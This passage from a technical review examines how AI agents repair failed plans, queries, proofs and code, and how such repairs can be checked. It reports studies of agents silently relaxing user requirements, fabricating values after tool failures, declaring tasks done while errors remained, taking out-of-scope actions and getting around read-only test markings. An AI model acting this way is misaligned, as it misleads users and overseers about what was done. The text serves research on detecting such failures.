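| Delete step 2 and list undated invoices as late | 2 | 1 | 3 | Some customers who aren't late get a reminder |
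| Replace steps 1 to 3 with the bookkeeper's own list of late customers | 3 | 1 | 4 | Every late customer gets a reminder |

The closest plan drops part of the goal, and the most distant one keeps all of it. The third plan relaxes the 30-day limit.

The measure also ignores the order of the steps. If the agent swaps steps 4 and 5, the distance is 0, but a mail failure would then leave the accounts full of reminders that nobody received. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, proposed a measure that takes account of both order and outcome. It starts from 1 and subtracts half the difference between the plans and half the difference between the final states they should produce. Suppose five of the customers with undated invoices are late, and the final state records which of the 1,000 customers got a reminder:

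```text
delete step 2:       1 − ½ × 1/9  − ½ × 5/1000  ≈ 0.94
use the contracts:   1 − ½ × 2/10 − ½ × 0       = 0.90
```

The deletion still gets the better score, because five missed customers are a tiny part of the final state. No similarity measure can replace checking that the new plan meets each of the user's requirements.

Keeping most of a plan can still be worthwhile, because other people may have approved it or arranged their work around it. Tewari's model adds a penalty for each action that a revision changes. In this model, repair is better when the damage is shallow and replanning is better when it is deep. The depth depends on how many later steps rely on the broken one. On average, the agent has to recheck 1 + *R*/*n* steps, where *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on another, directly or indirectly. In the invoice plan, each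 step needs the one before it, so *R* is 10 and the average is three steps. If the five steps were independent, the average would be one.

Language models are making new plans very easy to produce. In Tewari's model, once replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep an old plan is that others depend on it. The model also subtracts any loss of quality from the value of a repair. A dropped requirement would have to be counted as part of that loss, but an agent that hasn't noticed it would enter the loss as zero.

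These calculations need a plan with clearly separated actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that language models write their plans in ordinary prose, so formal plan repair requires translating the plan into a formal language and back. Either translation can also lose a requirement.

### Requirements that a repair relaxes

Travel plans are a convenient test because a program can check a new itinerary against the original request. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable in each of 500 accepted itineraries. A valid new itinerary existed in 375 cases. In the other 125, none did, and the right response was to report the conflict. A repair counted as valid only if it met all the original requirements, including the budget.

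The researchers compared three methods. The first replanned the whole trip with a language model and a constraint solver. The second used no language model and replaced the failed part of the plan, then a larger part if that didn't work. In the third, a language model edited the itinerary directly. The table gives some of the results, with the changes and the share of the plan kept averaged over successful repairs.

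| Method | Model | Changes | Plan kept | Possible cases repaired | Impossible cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.6 | 65% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.6 | 65% | 90.1% | 68% |
| Repair in stages | None | 1.0 | 93% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Direct edits | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.0 | 93% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Direct edits | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1.0 | 92% | 73.3% | 48% |

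A method could stay close to the old plan and still fail to recognise an impossible request. With direct edits, Gemini reported all 125 conflicts, but Qwen missed 65. Some of those misses may be itineraries that broke a requirement, but Yuan and colleagues also counted errors and timeouts as misses. Qwen therefore weakened at most 52% of the impossible requests, and possibly far fewer.

One factory planning system sometimes repaired a request by weakening its goal. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a system that uses a formal solver to find plans and language models to propose changes when no plan exists. One request required a depth of 2 mm and transport to station 15, but the drilling module could only manage depths of 5 to 10 mm and the conveyor ended at station 7. In two of five repetitions,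 the system proposed changing the destination to station 3, where the transport started. The solver then returned a valid plan with no transport step.

A person has to approve each change in this system, so an attentive user could have rejected this one. The researchers noticed the mistake when they judged the quality of the proposals. In a separate test of whole repairs, they counted a case as successful if the system applied the change and the solver then found a plan. All five cases passed, but a plan that left out the transport would also have passed.

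Fixing one requirement can also break another. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of agents planning a trip for a family of five on a $3,000 budget. The agents choose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720, which puts them $600 over. Cheaper lodging would fix the budget but might not fit the whole family. In tests on 9,000 tasks, the agents got 58.0% right without any repair. The paper's own repair method, which checks each repaired result against the requirements, raised this to 84.8%, but two of the four existing methods tested lowered it, to 50.4% and 48.4%.

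None of these figures measures how often a model relaxes a requirement without telling the user. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *AgentHabit*. They ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and had another model classify their behaviour, including how they handled conflicting user requirements. Most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. The tasks were new requests rather than repairs, but a repairer faces the same choice when it can't meet all the original requirements.

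If a request's requirements can't all be met, the user may care a great deal about which one is relaxed. *AWARE-US* (2026) points out that a solver can reliably detect a conflict but can't determine which requirement the user would rather relax. When no plan fits, the travel planner in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) leaves the choice to the user, offering the smallest change in budget, trip length or month that would make one possible.

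### Replacing a source that failed

An agent can also keep the plan's steps but change where the information comes from without saying so. If the order archive is offline, the agent might take the due dates from an old backup or make them up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that, after a tool failed, agents gave a value the tool hadn't returned, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt to name a failure state cut dishonest answers about tenfold.

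Partial results seem more dangerous than outright refusals. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that received incomplete data often accepted it immediately and based an answer on it. When a tool denied them permission, they usually reported the failure, though they fabricated an answer in 11% to 15% of cases.

These rates are for invented content. Switching from one real source to another would be harder to detect, since a date from an old backup is a real date and may be right.

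### Queries that run and queries that are right

Suppose the owner wants to leave out customers who are disputing their invoices. The agent writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, but gets a column name wrong:

```sql
-- Fails: the table has no column called "disputed"
SELECT customer FROM invoices
WHERE days_late > 30 AND disputed = 0;

-- Runs, and keeps the meaning
SELECT customer FROM invoices
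WHERE days_late > 30 AND in_dispute = 0;

-- Runs, but includes customers with disputed invoices
SELECT customer FROM invoices
WHERE days_late > 30;
```

Both repairs eliminate the error, so either would raise the share of queries that run by the same amount. To check whether a repair kept the query's meaning, a researcher can compare the rows that the repaired query returns with those from a query known to be right. This comparison can still miss a change in meaning, because the last query would also return the right rows if none of the invoices in the test database were in dispute.

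An agent can make the same kind of repair when a query returns an empty result, even without an error message. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on real web services that return zero rows when a search uses a value they don't recognise. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with zero rows. In just 11 of those, the agent tried a different value before answering, for example "security" instead of "information security", and none of the 11 recovered a result. In one run, the agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 rows, which would have passed a check for a non-empty result.

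*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured both the agent's search and its answer. The agents helped simulated users find social services in Indiana by filling in a structured search form. In half of the 240 conversations, no service matched the user's first preference. The user would accept an alternative, such as a different time, but revealed it only if the agent asked. A good agent would therefore ask, then change only the condition the user was willing to relax.

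| Model | First preference available | Right service | All search conditions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Yes | 82.5% | 49.2% |
| | No | 52.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 72.5% | 49.2% |
| | No | 55.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 85.0% | 40.8% |
| | No | 38.3% | 6.7% |

According to the paper, some agents gave up after an empty result, some broadened the search too far, and some lost other conditions when they tried again. The two halves of the test contain different conversations, so the drop doesn't measure how often a repair changed a particular query. The agents also searched with a form, which is simpler than SQL. But the table shows that agents often found the right service with a search that had lost or changed one of the user's conditions. A right answer therefore doesn't prove that a query kept its meaning, and the same search might not work for another user.

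### Theorems that compile after losing their content

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check the proofs. Before it can check a proof, the statement of the theorem has to compile, which means that every name and symbol must make sense to Lean. Suppose a model wants to state that there are infinitely many primes, in the form "for every number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n*". It uses a name that Lean's mathematical library doesn't contain:

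```lean
-- Doesn't compile: the library has no "Nat.IsPrime"
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.IsPrime p

-- Compiles, and keeps the meaning
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p

-- Compiles, but no longer mentions primes
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p
```

The last version states only that for every number there is a bigger one, which is the wrong theorem. The model could prove it in one line by choosing *n* + 1, and Lean would rightly accept the proof. A repair can also produce the wrong theorem by adding an assumption that is never true, such as a natural number being below zero, from which any conclusion validly follows.

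The share of statements that compile can't distinguish the two repairs, because both raise it equally. Proving in Lean that the original and repaired statements are equivalent is not enough either. The theorem about primes and the trivial one are both true, so proving each separately would also prove them equivalent. Checking whether a repair preserved the meaning requires either a mathematician to read the statements or a comparison that allows only very simple steps between them.

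### Repairs that outlive their task

A wrong repair usually harms one task, but some systems store their repairs and reuse them. The web agent ActionEngine adds corrections to its stored description of a website, and Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of these corrections. A program first explored four websites and wrote the descriptions. The agent then practised on tasks similar to the test tasks, and its repairer corrected the descriptions whenever something failed. The agent succeeded at 73.1% of the test tasks with the original descriptions and 91.2% with the corrected ones.

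This is good evidence that stored repairs can help, because the researchers scored the answers rather than whether the program ran. Most of the corrections were also fairly safe. They fixed how the agent located a button, added a pause while a page loaded, or described more accurately what an action did. The repairer wasn't allowed to store shortcuts for particular tasks.

Other stored repairs change what a system treats as possible. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a robot's planner reports that a task involving a microwave is unsolvable. A language model finds that the planner's list of actions doesn't include starting the microwave and adds that action. The system saves this correction and plans again. The correction was right in this case. If the model had added an action the robot couldn't perform, the planner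 could have produced a plan the robot couldn't carry out, and the mistake would have stayed in the store.

Repairs can also become training data for a new model. In *MAGMA-GEN*, Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose corrections to a simulated robot's failed attempts. They then reran each attempt from the same state, with the same random faults, and kept an action for training only if the robot could then complete its current goal. A robot trained this way recovered from 26.3% of introduced faults, compared with 16.7% for the best alternative and 5.0% for an adapted version of a method that repairs whole failed attempts afterwards.

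### Errors that remain in the world

Long-running agents work from a history of their own actions, and a harness may edit that history to save space or to remove a mistake that might confuse the model. But the mistake may have changed something outside the history, such as a database, and editing the history doesn't undo that. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the edited history no longer matches the state outside it.

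In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers stopped them at 319 points where an agent had already saved a wrong value. They edited the history in different ways, left the wrong value in place and had another model continue. They then counted how many of the next few entries that still needed the right value got it.

| What the history contained | Entries right |
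|---|---|
| The original mistake | 50.1% |
| The mistake, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| The mistake, plus a note naming it and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| A false record that the agent had saved the right value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contained the right value, but the note helped the next model, while the cleaned history left it worse off than no edit. One likely reason is that a model doesn't go back to an entry marked as done in its history. That can't fully explain the result, because most of the loss was in other entries. The two edits also differed in source as well as truth, since the note came from the user and the cleaned history's false record appeared as the agent's own action.

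The second experiment used simulated everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, the researchers either kept or undid the change, and either kept the success message or replaced it with a failure message. Two models then tried to finish the task.

| | Message of success | Message of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 48.9% finished | 38.5% finished |
| The change is missing | 28.5% finished | 45.4% finished |

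The models did better when the message was true. A false success message often led them to skip a step that was still needed, and a false failure message could lead them to repeat a step that had already worked. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. If the row recorded a reminder, the customer's account would show two reminders. The failure message stated that no data had changed, so a vaguer one might have done less harm.

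The researchers created these disagreements on purpose, so the results don't measure how often real harnesses cause them. But agents also produced them on their own in the unedited runs that supplied the first experiment. Agents declared the task done 1,074 times in those runs, and in 393 cases (37%) the grid still held a wrong value that the agent's own history recorded as successfully saved.

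## Checking a repair against what was intended

To catch silent changes, a developer has to add a check that covers more than the original failure. The check needs something to compare the repair with, such as a trusted version of the program, more tests, a written description of the intent or another model's assessment. It can still accept a wrong repair or reject a right one.

### Comparing two versions of a program

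*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences in behaviour. The tester doesn't need to know every right answer in advance, only to judge the cases where the versions disagree. PatchDiff, the method with which Wang and colleagues exposed the faulty SymPy patch, automates the search for such cases. It compares a tool's patch with the developers' fix in four steps:

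1. **Find the affected functions.** PatchDiff runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chains of calls that lead from a test to a changed function. The first function in each chain that isn't itself part of a test becomes a target. Developers already test these functions directly, so they probably have definite expectations about them. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets, choosing those closest to the change.
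2. **Write tests that separate the versions.** A language model receives both patches and the relevant code. For each target, it writes ten test files that should pass on one version and fail on the other. If a file doesn't separate the versions and some of its tests fail on both, the model has two rounds to correct it.
3. **Discard unreliable tests.** PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times on each version. It keeps the test only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.
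4. **Judge the difference.** A person reads the bug report, the patches and the test, and decides which behaviour is right.

Tests seem to find more differences when they target the changed code. On 133 patches, PatchDiff found a difference for 56, while two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pynguin produced tests for only three of the patches and CoverUp for 40.

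The last step is the hardest to automate, because bug reports often don't make clear which behaviour is right. Two of the four patches the researchers judged correct differed only on inputs the program was never meant to accept. Rejecting every patch that differed would have discarded those two, and possibly many of the undecided ones.

PatchDiff also needs a trusted version to compare against. A benchmark has the developers' fix, but a repair loop has no such version, because it would not need to write a repair if it already had a correct one.

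### Comparing with the version before the repair

A repair loop can compare its repair with the version that failed, which is wrong about something but often right about most things. CodeStory's SymPy patch differs from the original code in two ways, both when evaluation is off. It accepts real coordinates, as the user asked, but it also mistakenly accepts imaginary ones. Comparing the versions doesn't show which change is the mistake, but a reviewer with the bug report could see that it mentions only real coordinates.

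Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged certainly incorrect, 14 changed behaviour that nobody had asked the tool to change. Comparing the patched program with the old version could in principle have revealed all 14 if the tests had included the right inputs, though the researchers didn't try this. The method is much weaker on the six partial fixes, because a bug that the patch doesn't fix behaves the same way in both versions.

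The invoice script shows how this could work in an agent's loop. The old script can't process the whole table, but it can process the 960 invoices with due dates, and the repaired script should list the same 120 customers for those. If the repairer had also lowered the limit from 30 days to 14, the lists would probably differ. The repair that fills in 1970 would pass this comparison, so the developer should also review each invoice on which only the old script failed, which would reveal the 40 unjustified reminders.

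Both scripts would have to run with email switched off, or the comparison itself would send real reminders. The harness can check a single tool call without running it, by listing the arguments that the repairer added, removed or changed. This list would show that `days_late` had disappeared from a reminder call.

### Hidden tests

If a project has plenty of tests, the developer can withhold some from the repairer. Withheld tests exposed many overfitted patches in Smith and colleagues' study. But GenProg also did better in that study when it had more tests, so withholding some may make the repairs worse.

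A hidden test is useful only while its results stay out of the repair loop. If the harness sends each failure back for another try, the loop will eventually keep a repair that happens to pass, even if the model never reads the test. It is better to run the hidden tests once, at the end, and have a person look at any failure. Hidden tests can also be too strict, as many in SWE-Bench Pro are, and then a person will spend time reviewing correct repairs.

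A new script that an agent wrote a minute ago usually has no tests to hide.

### Tests that agents write

An agent can write the missing tests itself. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how often agents do this and whether it helps. Six models attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using a simple harness that let them choose whether to write tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

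These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also reran four of them with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant for any model. For three models, the number of calls or the amount of text processed changed substantially. However, the agents didn't always follow the new prompt, and they could still run the project's existing tests.

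Many of the agents' test files were weak checks because they contained more print statements than assertions, which fail if a value is wrong. Printing a value helps an agent understand a program, but a print statement doesn't fail when a repair is bad. An assertion with the wrong expected value can also lead the agent away from a good repair.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured which repairs would pass tests written by agents. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and used the benchmarks' official tests to label each patch as correct or wrong. They then had 12 combinations of agent and model write new tests for each task, and ran those tests on all of the task's patches.

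| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected more wrong patches than those from any of the other 11, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. Its tests reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one for just 9.2% of the tasks, which was still the best result in the study. The standard is strict, since the average task had about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones, and the researchers had removed the tasks whose bugs were easiest to reproduce.

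The rejection rates are probably higher than a repair loop would achieve. A patch counted as wrong if it failed the official tests for any reason, so some of the wrong patches may have had obvious faults. A wrong repair that has already passed one check is likely to be harder to catch.

In one of the tasks, a reasonable test made both kinds of mistake. The web server Caddy failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty version and passed on the developers' fix. But the test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error if the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The bug report mentioned neither point, so the agent had guessed at both, and its guesses differed from what the developers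 intended.

Asking an agent to use a better testing technique may not help. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write software for the compression format Zstd under 26 prompt conditions, then ran hidden tests on the results. Most of the prompts named a technique or tool, such as fuzzing or formal proof. None did dramatically better than the rest, and the prompt with no added instruction did well above average. The agents tended to use each technique superficially. For a feature that reads four streams of data, an agent might write a test with four identical streams, which would pass even if the program swapped two of them. The agents were writing new code rather than repairing actions, but a repairer's tests could have the same weakness.

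Agents' tests seem more useful for protecting a finished repair than for judging one. In the study of over-editing, when small bugs were later planted, the agents' tests caught more of them than the project's existing tests did. Judging a repair is harder because the test has to predict what the program should do, instead of just recording what it does now. Better training could help. When Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples chosen because their tests separated correct patches from wrong ones well, its score on the severe standard roughly tripled, and its repairs improved.

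Even very good tests don't rule out sabotage. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* that a patch can pass every test and still contain a flaw somebody planted on purpose.

### Writing down the intent first

In the Caddy task, the agent's guesses about the intent were buried in the details of a test. Some repair systems instead have the model write down what the program should do before changing the code.

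*Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes AdverIntent-Agent, a system that writes down three competing guesses about what a program was meant to do. In one example, a faulty function should count certain letters in a piece of text. The developers' failing test expects 1 for "aBCdEf". The table shows the result of applying each guess to that text and to a second one.

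| Possible intent | "aBCdEf" | "AeioOU" |
|---|---|---|
| Count all uppercase vowels | 1 | 3 |
| Count uppercase vowels, looking only at every other letter | 1 | 2 |
| Count vowels of either case, looking only at every other letter | 2 | 3 |

The developers' test rules out the third guess but can't distinguish between the first two. The second is right, so a repair based on the first would pass the test but still be wrong. AdverIntent-Agent writes extra tests whose expected results differ between its guesses, and discards a guess that is too similar to the first. It then writes patches for each remaining guess and runs them against the developers' tests as well as its own.

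Ye and colleagues compared the three guesses with the real intent for each of 300 bugs in Java programs. The first guess was right for 62.0% of the bugs, and at least one of the three was right for 81.7%. For the other 18.3%, the system had no right guess to choose from. These figures are approximate, because a language model worked out the real intent from the developers' fix and another model call compared it with the guesses.

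The extra tests made a modest difference, removing overfitted patches for 12 bugs in the larger of two benchmarks and 7 in the other. On the larger benchmark, when the system had to locate the faults itself, it found patches that passed the developers' tests for 135 bugs but correct patches for only 77.

*Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (Zhu, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeRepair, which works with one description at a time. A model describes the faulty code's purpose, inputs, outputs and behaviour. It then corrects the description using the failing tests and writes new code from the corrected version. If the new code fails, the model revises the description and tries again.

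In one of the paper's examples, a program that reads command-line options has to handle an option it doesn't recognise. The model's first description wrongly treated everything after such an option as ordinary text. The model corrected the description after a test failed. But the loop ends when all the tests pass, so a wrong description that no test contradicts would go uncorrected.

In each of two sets of Java bugs, VibeRepair produced repairs that passed the tests for 223 bugs. Of these, 174 in the first set and 178 in the second were correct, so about a fifth of the passing repairs were wrong. For an earlier system that used the same model, GPT-4o, the shares were 29% and 24%, so VibeRepair's step of writing a description first may have helped. The systems were given the locations of the faults, which made the task easier.

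Both systems infer the intent mainly from the faulty program and its tests. This is risky if whoever wrote the program misunderstood the goal. For the invoice script that counts 30 days from the wrong date, a model would reasonably describe the intent as "list customers whose invoice was issued more than 30 days ago". A repair could follow that description and still email the wrong people, and tests based on the description would reject the correct repair.

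The owner could spot the mistake much more easily in that sentence than in the script. Ye and colleagues suggest having developers choose between written intents instead of reviewing patches, though they didn't test this with developers.

### Model judges

A language model can also judge a finished repair directly. This requires no trusted version or tests, so it can be used almost anywhere, but the model's mistakes are hard to predict.

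*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters for Google's internal repair agent. The first, *abstention*, runs before the agent starts. A model reads the bug report and estimates how likely the agent is to succeed. If the estimate is too low, the agent doesn't attempt the repair.

The second filter, *validation*, checks each finished patch. It first rejects patches that don't build or fail existing tests. A model then uses the bug report and the original contents of the files the agent edited to write a "fix specification", which lists what a correct repair should do. In another call, the model compares the patch with this specification and returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score.

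The researchers tried the filters on 174 bugs that Google's staff had reported. The agent attempted each bug 20 times, and a patch counted as successful if it passed a hidden test for the bug.

| Filters | Bugs left | Chance that a remaining patch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention, then patches the judge calls correct | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention, then the top quarter by confidence | 25 | 35% |
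| Abstention, then the top tenth by confidence | 12 | 53% |

Validation alone reached 29% at its strictest setting. With both filters, a reviewer would see a patch for only 12 of the 174 bugs, and nearly half of those patches would still be wrong.

The filters also lost many good repairs. On a separate set of bugs, abstention kept only 41% of those the agent could fix. Only about 11% of single tries had succeeded to begin with, and strict validation reduced the share that were both successful and accepted by seven percentage points. The loss may be acceptable for Google's purpose, which was to save reviewers' time.

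The judge accepted 28% of the wrong patches when the specification was written first, compared with 64% when it read the agent's whole session without a specification. At the strictest setting, the rates were nearly equal, at 4% and 6%. Cambronero and colleagues acknowledge that the specification may be wrong and mislead the judge. It may also repeat the agent's mistakes, because it covers the files the agent chose to edit, which may be the wrong ones.

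A judge added less when a good test already existed. In a set of 50 bugs found by automatic tools, each with a test that reproduced it, a person rated an average of 50% of the patches that passed the test as equivalent to the developers' fix. Strict validation raised this rate to 62%, and the judge without a specification raised it to 65%. For the two most common types of bug, validation barely helped and sometimes lowered the rate. This may be because a patch can fix a timing fault by adding a lock, which looks right to a judge, but hold the lock longer than Google's developers would accept.

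A judge that has the developers' fix can do better. The judge in Huang and colleagues' kernel study compares each patch with the developers' version nine times and takes a majority vote. It agreed with earlier human comparisons for about 90% of 79 bugs. But few patches match the developers' fix, so a judge could reach high agreement by always answering "no". If only a fifth matched, that judge would be right 80% of the time. The study's judge had an F1 score of 83%, which combines the share of real matches it found with the share of its claimed matches that were real. Having the developers' fix does not guarantee accurate judgments, though. 1Password's graders also had the real fixes, and they agreed with human reviewers far less often.

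Judges may also become less reliable as repairers improve. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge patches by 35 coding agents for the same 250 issues. The judges received only the project's name, the issue and the patch. They were more likely to accept failed patches from more capable agents. A follow-up with eight other agents found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly. Perhaps a strong agent's wrong patches look more like right ones. The benchmark's tests determined which patches counted as failed, so some of those patches may have been right.

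A developer can't rely on a judge's previously measured error rates after upgrading the repairer. When Li used error rates measured on an agent's old version to correct the new version's scores, the error in comparing the two versions grew from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

Models may also grade their own work differently from others' work. Li cites earlier studies in which judges favoured their own output, which is consistent with the blind spot that *Self-Correction Bench* found. A separate judge avoids this bias, but it has to be good at the task, as the reviews by Claude and Codex showed.

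### What a judge's errors add up to

A simple calculation shows what a judge's two error rates mean for the user. Suppose 100 repairs have passed their check and 33 of them are wrong, close to the share of Opus 4.7's attack-stopping patches that failed the developer's tests. An invented judge catches 80% of the wrong repairs and mistakenly rejects 15% of the right ones:

```text
wrong but accepted:           33 × 0.20  ≈  6.6
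right and accepted:           67 × 0.85  ≈ 57
wrong among those accepted:   6.6/63.6   ≈ 10%
right but rejected:           67 × 0.15  ≈ 10
```

The judge reduces the share of wrong repairs from 33% to about 10%, but also rejects ten good ones. The table repeats the calculation with Lu and colleagues' rates for agent-written tests, assuming that every wrong patch the tests don't reject is accepted.

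| Extra check | Wrong among those accepted | Good repairs lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0 |
| The invented judge | 10% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's tests | 10% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8's tests | 14% | 16 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests leave about the same share of wrong repairs as the invented judge but discard three times as many good ones. A developer who compared checks only by how many wrong repairs they catch would still choose the tests.

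The value of a judge also depends on how many of the repairs were wrong to begin with. If only 11 of the 100 were wrong, about 3% of the repairs accepted by the same judge would be wrong. But it would reject 13 good repairs and only nine wrong ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes.

Adding a second judge with the same error rates would reduce the 10% to about 3% and raise the number of good repairs lost to 19, if the two judges' mistakes were independent. Two copies of one model are likely to share many of their mistakes, so the second would help much less.

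The number of wrong repairs that reach the user also depends on what happens to the rejected ones. If the 36 or so that the invented judge rejects go to a person, the user receives between six and seven wrong repairs without warning. If the loop instead keeps trying until the judge accepts a repair for every task, about ten of the 100 final repairs will be wrong, even if each new try is as good as the first. Some developers also train new models on repairs that passed, and Le and colleagues warn that each wrong one teaches the model to produce more superficial fixes of the same kind.

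## Limiting what the repairer may do on its own

Checking a finished repair is too late if the repair has already sent an email. Developers can also limit in advance what the repairer knows, which files it may edit, how many times it may try, and which actions it may take without permission. Experiments have tested several of these limits, but almost none of these experiments measured whether the repair preserved the original intent. The other limits are supported only by reasoning, not by experiments.

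### The goal and the tests

The easiest safeguard is to send the repairer the user's request along with the error. This helps prevent wrong guesses, such as correcting `isue_date` to `issue_date` when the user wanted the due date, but it makes the prompt longer.

The nearest evidence comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that did more than a harmless request called for, for example by deleting unrelated files. Removing the stated scope from the request raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. The study used new tasks rather than repairs. Because a scope sets limits as well as a goal, it seems wise to give the repairer the user's own words, including any restrictions, instead of a summary of the goal.

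Tests can be made read-only to stop a repairer from editing them to match a broken program. But *Door's Locked, Try the Window* found that coding agents often get around a read-only marking, and that only an explicit instruction to stop and report reliably prevented this.

A more reliable approach is to let the agent edit the tests, then restore the originals before running the check. SWE-bench does this when it grades patches, so an edited test can't affect the result. The agent can still add useful tests of its own. But if an original test is wrong, the loop will reject every correct repair until a person changes the test. Protecting the tests also doesn't prevent a repair from special-casing the test's input.

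### Small edits

Asking for a small edit is meant to prevent changes that nobody requested. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured the effect on 400 short Python functions in which they had planted one or two small bugs. They knew the smallest fix for each function, so they could calculate how much more a model had changed:

```text
excess = share of code the model changed − share the smallest fix changes
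```

Both prompts contained an instruction to fix the function, and one added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, the added words reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 points overall.

Large edits can change what a function does. The researchers had a language model classify 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. Of these, 34.7% changed the function's outputs or side effects, and 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks. These were the most extreme repairs, so the figures don't apply to repairs in general. It's also unclear how much the instruction reduces changes in behaviour, rather than just the amount of code changed.

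Training may work better than a prompt. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with a reward that shrank as the excess grew, so a passing repair with too much excess could score lower than a failing one. On unfamiliar kinds of bug, the model's average excess was 0.050, compared with 0.189 for a model rewarded only for passing, and its repairs passed slightly more often.

The instruction seems much less useful in whole projects. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* cites earlier work in which such prompts barely helped at that scale. Its researchers also reverted each block of code in thousands of passing patches and reran the tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of a patch's blocks were unneeded, and 89% of the unneeded blocks they examined changed the program's behaviour. But about 14% of the blocks in the developers'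 own fixes were also unneeded by this measure, so some of this code probably serves a purpose that the tests don't cover.

A harness that trims patches automatically risks removing code the task needs. When the researchers removed every block that the tests visible to the agent didn't require, they eliminated 67% of the unneeded code. But more than half of what they removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

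### A limit on tries

As the retry calculation showed, a cap on tries prevents silent errors most often when the repairer can't do the task, but it also loses good repairs that a later try would have found.

Another repair attempt can be worthwhile if the repairer gets a reliable signal that the work is wrong. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 95% of the requests when given them one at a time, but only 51% in chains, because they missed mistakes and then built on them. A single outside message that the work was wrong, followed by one round of repair, raised the 51% to 59%. The agents' own judgment was a poor substitute for that message, since they were right only 53% of the time when asked whether an implementation was correct.

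Gupta didn't compare different caps, so the case for a low one still rests on that calculation and on the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues and by Arimbur. A cap is unlikely to keep edits small, since stopping agents early in the over-editing study raised the share of code that was needed from 70% to only 71%.

### Declining and asking

A repairer that declines a vague task, or asks about it, doesn't have to silently pick one reading. In *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?*, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) tested whether models recognise such tasks. Their benchmark, BouncerBench, uses 1,699 bug reports from SWE-bench, each rated for clarity by three developers. Declining was the right answer for the 650 reports (38%) that at least one developer found too vague to work from.

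| System | Vague reports declined | Clear reports wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.8% | 5.4% |
| Codex, running o4-mini | 21.5% | 4.0% |
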